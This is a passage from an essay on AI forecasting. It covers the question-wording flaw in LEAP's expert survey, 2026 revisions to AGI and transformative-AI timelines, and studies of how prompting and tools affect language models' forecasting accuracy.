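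LEAP's first published results had this problem. They stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) points out that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. The 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid" may still think rapid progress is impossible, if they expect a minority to vote that way whatever happens.

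The critic titotal, who had also taken apart the *AI 2027* models, worked through the consequences and pressed the institute to fix the report. An invented example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so if it does not. The expected share is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

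An average answer of 23% would then imply a real probability of about 16%. If the panellist expected 60% to vote "rapid" when it happened and 20% when it did not, the same answer would imply a probability of 7.5%. We cannot recover the probability without knowing what people expected of their colleagues. At least one superforecaster also admitted misreading the question, and other respondents may have done the same.

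The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It worded the question this way because people may disagree by 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a definite answer against which to score the forecasts. Titotal suggested also asking for the plain probability, which readers want to know even though nobody could score it.

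Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panellists had to pick one of the three scenarios, so a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expected almost no progress.

### Revisions in 2026

LEAP's spring 2026 survey repeated one of its first questions, about how large an effect AI will have had by 2040. Panellists spread their probability over a scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. LEAP also gives the industrial revolution as an example of level 9, so the experts' chance of transformative AI by 2040 is the total for levels 9 and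 10, about 35%, up from 32% the previous summer. Superforecasters gave about 31%. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose by 0.20 for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters, who had been more cautious.

LEAP also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

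The institute's headline gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, but that date applies only if AGI arrives this century, and their median probability for that was 80%. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the chance reaches 50% only around 2057. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, well below the 35% that the same experts gave to AI having an effect as large as the industrial revolution's by 2040. Presumably many of them think that AI can transform the world without meeting so strict a definition of AGI, or before most of a panel would agree that it had met it.

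This survey closed on 11 May, before AI solved the Millennium problems and METR reported on the pace of work at Anthropic. In November, after both events, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*).

Revisions this large do not by themselves show that the earlier forecasts were careless, because new evidence should change a forecast. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a problem, though. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year already has a reason to choose it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. Forecasters in the tournament, LEAP and Sentinel all expected slower progress than occurred, which suggests that forecasters as a group have been adjusting too little.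 The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, since its dates moved later before they moved earlier.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters on its own set of questions. Companies build these systems from ordinary language models, adding programs that divide the research among several copies of the model and have them debate the answer.

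Developers often instruct the models to start from a base rate and then adjust, as Tetlock advises people to do. Tetlock and Mellers helped to test this instruction and 36 others in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The study put 100 questions to four models from 2024, first plainly and then with each instruction added. One version told the model to begin with "the historical frequency of similar events". The table gives the change in the Brier score, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the models averaged about 0.21 to 0.23.

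| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine similar cases and count how often the event occurs | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of instructions tested. In the main analysis, which adjusted for differences in question difficulty and model ability, no instruction helped significantly. Asking for several reference classes helped even less than asking for one base rate. The Bayesian instruction clearly made forecasts worse. It also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain question, so it probably made the models more confident without adding information.

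In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined instructions and added two models that reason at length before answering. Combining the base-rate instruction with a request to think step by step made no difference, and none of the combinations reliably helped. This is weaker evidence against base rates than it appears, because the models could not look anything up and might not have remembered the historical frequencies. A base rate could also add little on some questions, such as whether it would be warmer in a French town a week later.

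Current AI systems can collect past cases themselves. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, argues that this is their main advantage. People rely on judgement because counting past cases for every part of a forecast takes too long, but an AI can do a week of this research in half an hour.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, gave 12 models a news archive to search and a tool for running calculations, including base rates. All 12 forecast better with the tools, but none was as accurate as prediction market prices. The gains were largest when there was more fresh news, which suggests that the news helped more than the calculations did. The experiment did not test base rates separately, so it remains unclear whether telling a modern system to start from a base rate improves its forecasts.

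All of these tests use questions that resolve within weeks or months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that researchers still need to learn how quickly the skill fades on other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes an example of how it could fade. Alexander asked a leading system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, citing fifty years of failed vaccine research and several requirements that all had to be met, and described the target as extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration".

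If the 7% applies only to a world without transformative AI, we also need to account for a world with it. Suppose there is a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, as LEAP's experts think, and a 30% chance that it would halve the number of colds in time. The forecast becomes 0.65 × 7% + 0.35 × 30%, or about 15%. Fifty years of vaccine research are a good reference class for the 7% but a poor one for the 30%, so even a forecast about colds depends on how likely transformative AI is.
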